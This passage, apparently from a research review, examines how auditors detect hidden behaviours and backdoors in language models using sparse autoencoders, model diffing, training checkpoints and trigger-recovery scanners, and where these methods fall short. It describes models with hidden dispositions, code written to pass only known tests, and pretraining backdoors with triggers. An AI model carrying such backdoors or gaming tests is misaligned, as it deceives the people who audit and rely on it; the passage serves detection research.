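The SAE helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it did so in 8, because features about regulation led it to ask the right questions. But the black-box tool that worked best overall succeeded in 15 runs.

In another case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that works only on the known tests. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Examining a better layer would not have helped, because the SAE had already found the relevant evidence.

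The benchmark did not test model diffing, since none of its tools compares a model with an earlier copy. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing how models differ, one using SAEs and one using a language model to write the descriptions. The language model did about as well as the SAE method, and its descriptions were usually more abstract. When a disposition shows in ordinary answers, comparing answers may therefore be a better first step than choosing a layer.

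None of these tools uses a change profile to choose its layers. The comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and it found that combining layers works well without a change profile. A fair test of the search order would let auditors examine only a limited number of layers, and would compare results from the most-changed layers, the middle layers and a random selection.

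### What an auditor needs

A clean earlier model helps an auditor most, because ADL, Diff Mining and the weight comparisons all depend on one. It can be older than the version immediately before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues compared models that had learned false facts with the base models from before chat tuning, and their agent did about as well as it had with the immediately preceding versions. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's weights directly, without an earlier model, detection ranged from perfect to near random.

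Checkpoints can also show when a behaviour appeared. Suppose a developer saved enough checkpoints to divide a training run into 64 intervals, and the auditor has a test for the behaviour. If the behaviour persists once the model has learned it, the auditor can test the middle checkpoint, keep halving the remaining range, and find the right interval in six tests. The auditor can then examine the data from that interval, if the developer recorded it. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour would have to compare all 64 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and decide which differences look wrong.

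Checkpoints may also reveal a backdoor before it works properly. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method at different stages of a backdoor's training, related prompts stood out within the first few dozen steps, when the backdoor still misfired on many prompts without the trigger. But the researchers already knew which prompts to watch, so an auditor might not have recognised the signal.

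The order in which layers settle might also help an auditor. Early layers usually change little late in pretraining, so a sudden change there would be more unusual than the same change near the output. But developers often change the mix of training data towards the end, which could also cause a sudden change in the early layers. To be useful, the method would have to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary change of data.

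An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can more easily find an input that produces it. Activation patching and weight patching both require such an input. A change profile would be most useful before the auditor has one, but at that stage the auditor cannot check whether the layers it picks out matter.

### When the backdoor dates from pretraining

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can miss a backdoor that entered during pretraining, because both models have it. For example, Gaperon's language switches entered during pretraining, so the weights behind them might hardly have changed during later fine-tuning, and a profile of that fine-tuning might not reveal them.

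Pretraining checkpoints could help if the developer kept them. Barez and colleagues note that SAEs can learn from the differences in activations between such checkpoints, just as they can from the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The earliest checkpoints are the least likely to contain a backdoor, but they differ from the final model in almost every way. Neighbouring checkpoints are easier to compare, although a backdoor learned gradually from examples scattered through the data might change very little from one to the next.

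Activation matching needs a clean model but not an earlier version of the suspect. For some suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues used a relative from the same model family. The two models may then differ in harmless ways, such as how they handle refusals, and a relative trained on the same poisoned data could have the same backdoor. An exact phrase like Gaperon's Latin trigger might also be hard to find this way, because few ordinary prompts resemble it.

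Other methods need only the suspect model, not an earlier copy. Haselhorst and colleagues describe a scanner that recovers triggers by getting a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, but they found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoor. A probe like the one for sleeper agents can work without the trigger if the auditor has a rough idea of the behaviour. The prompting tools that did best in AuditBench were tested on dispositions and may never produce an exact trigger by chance.
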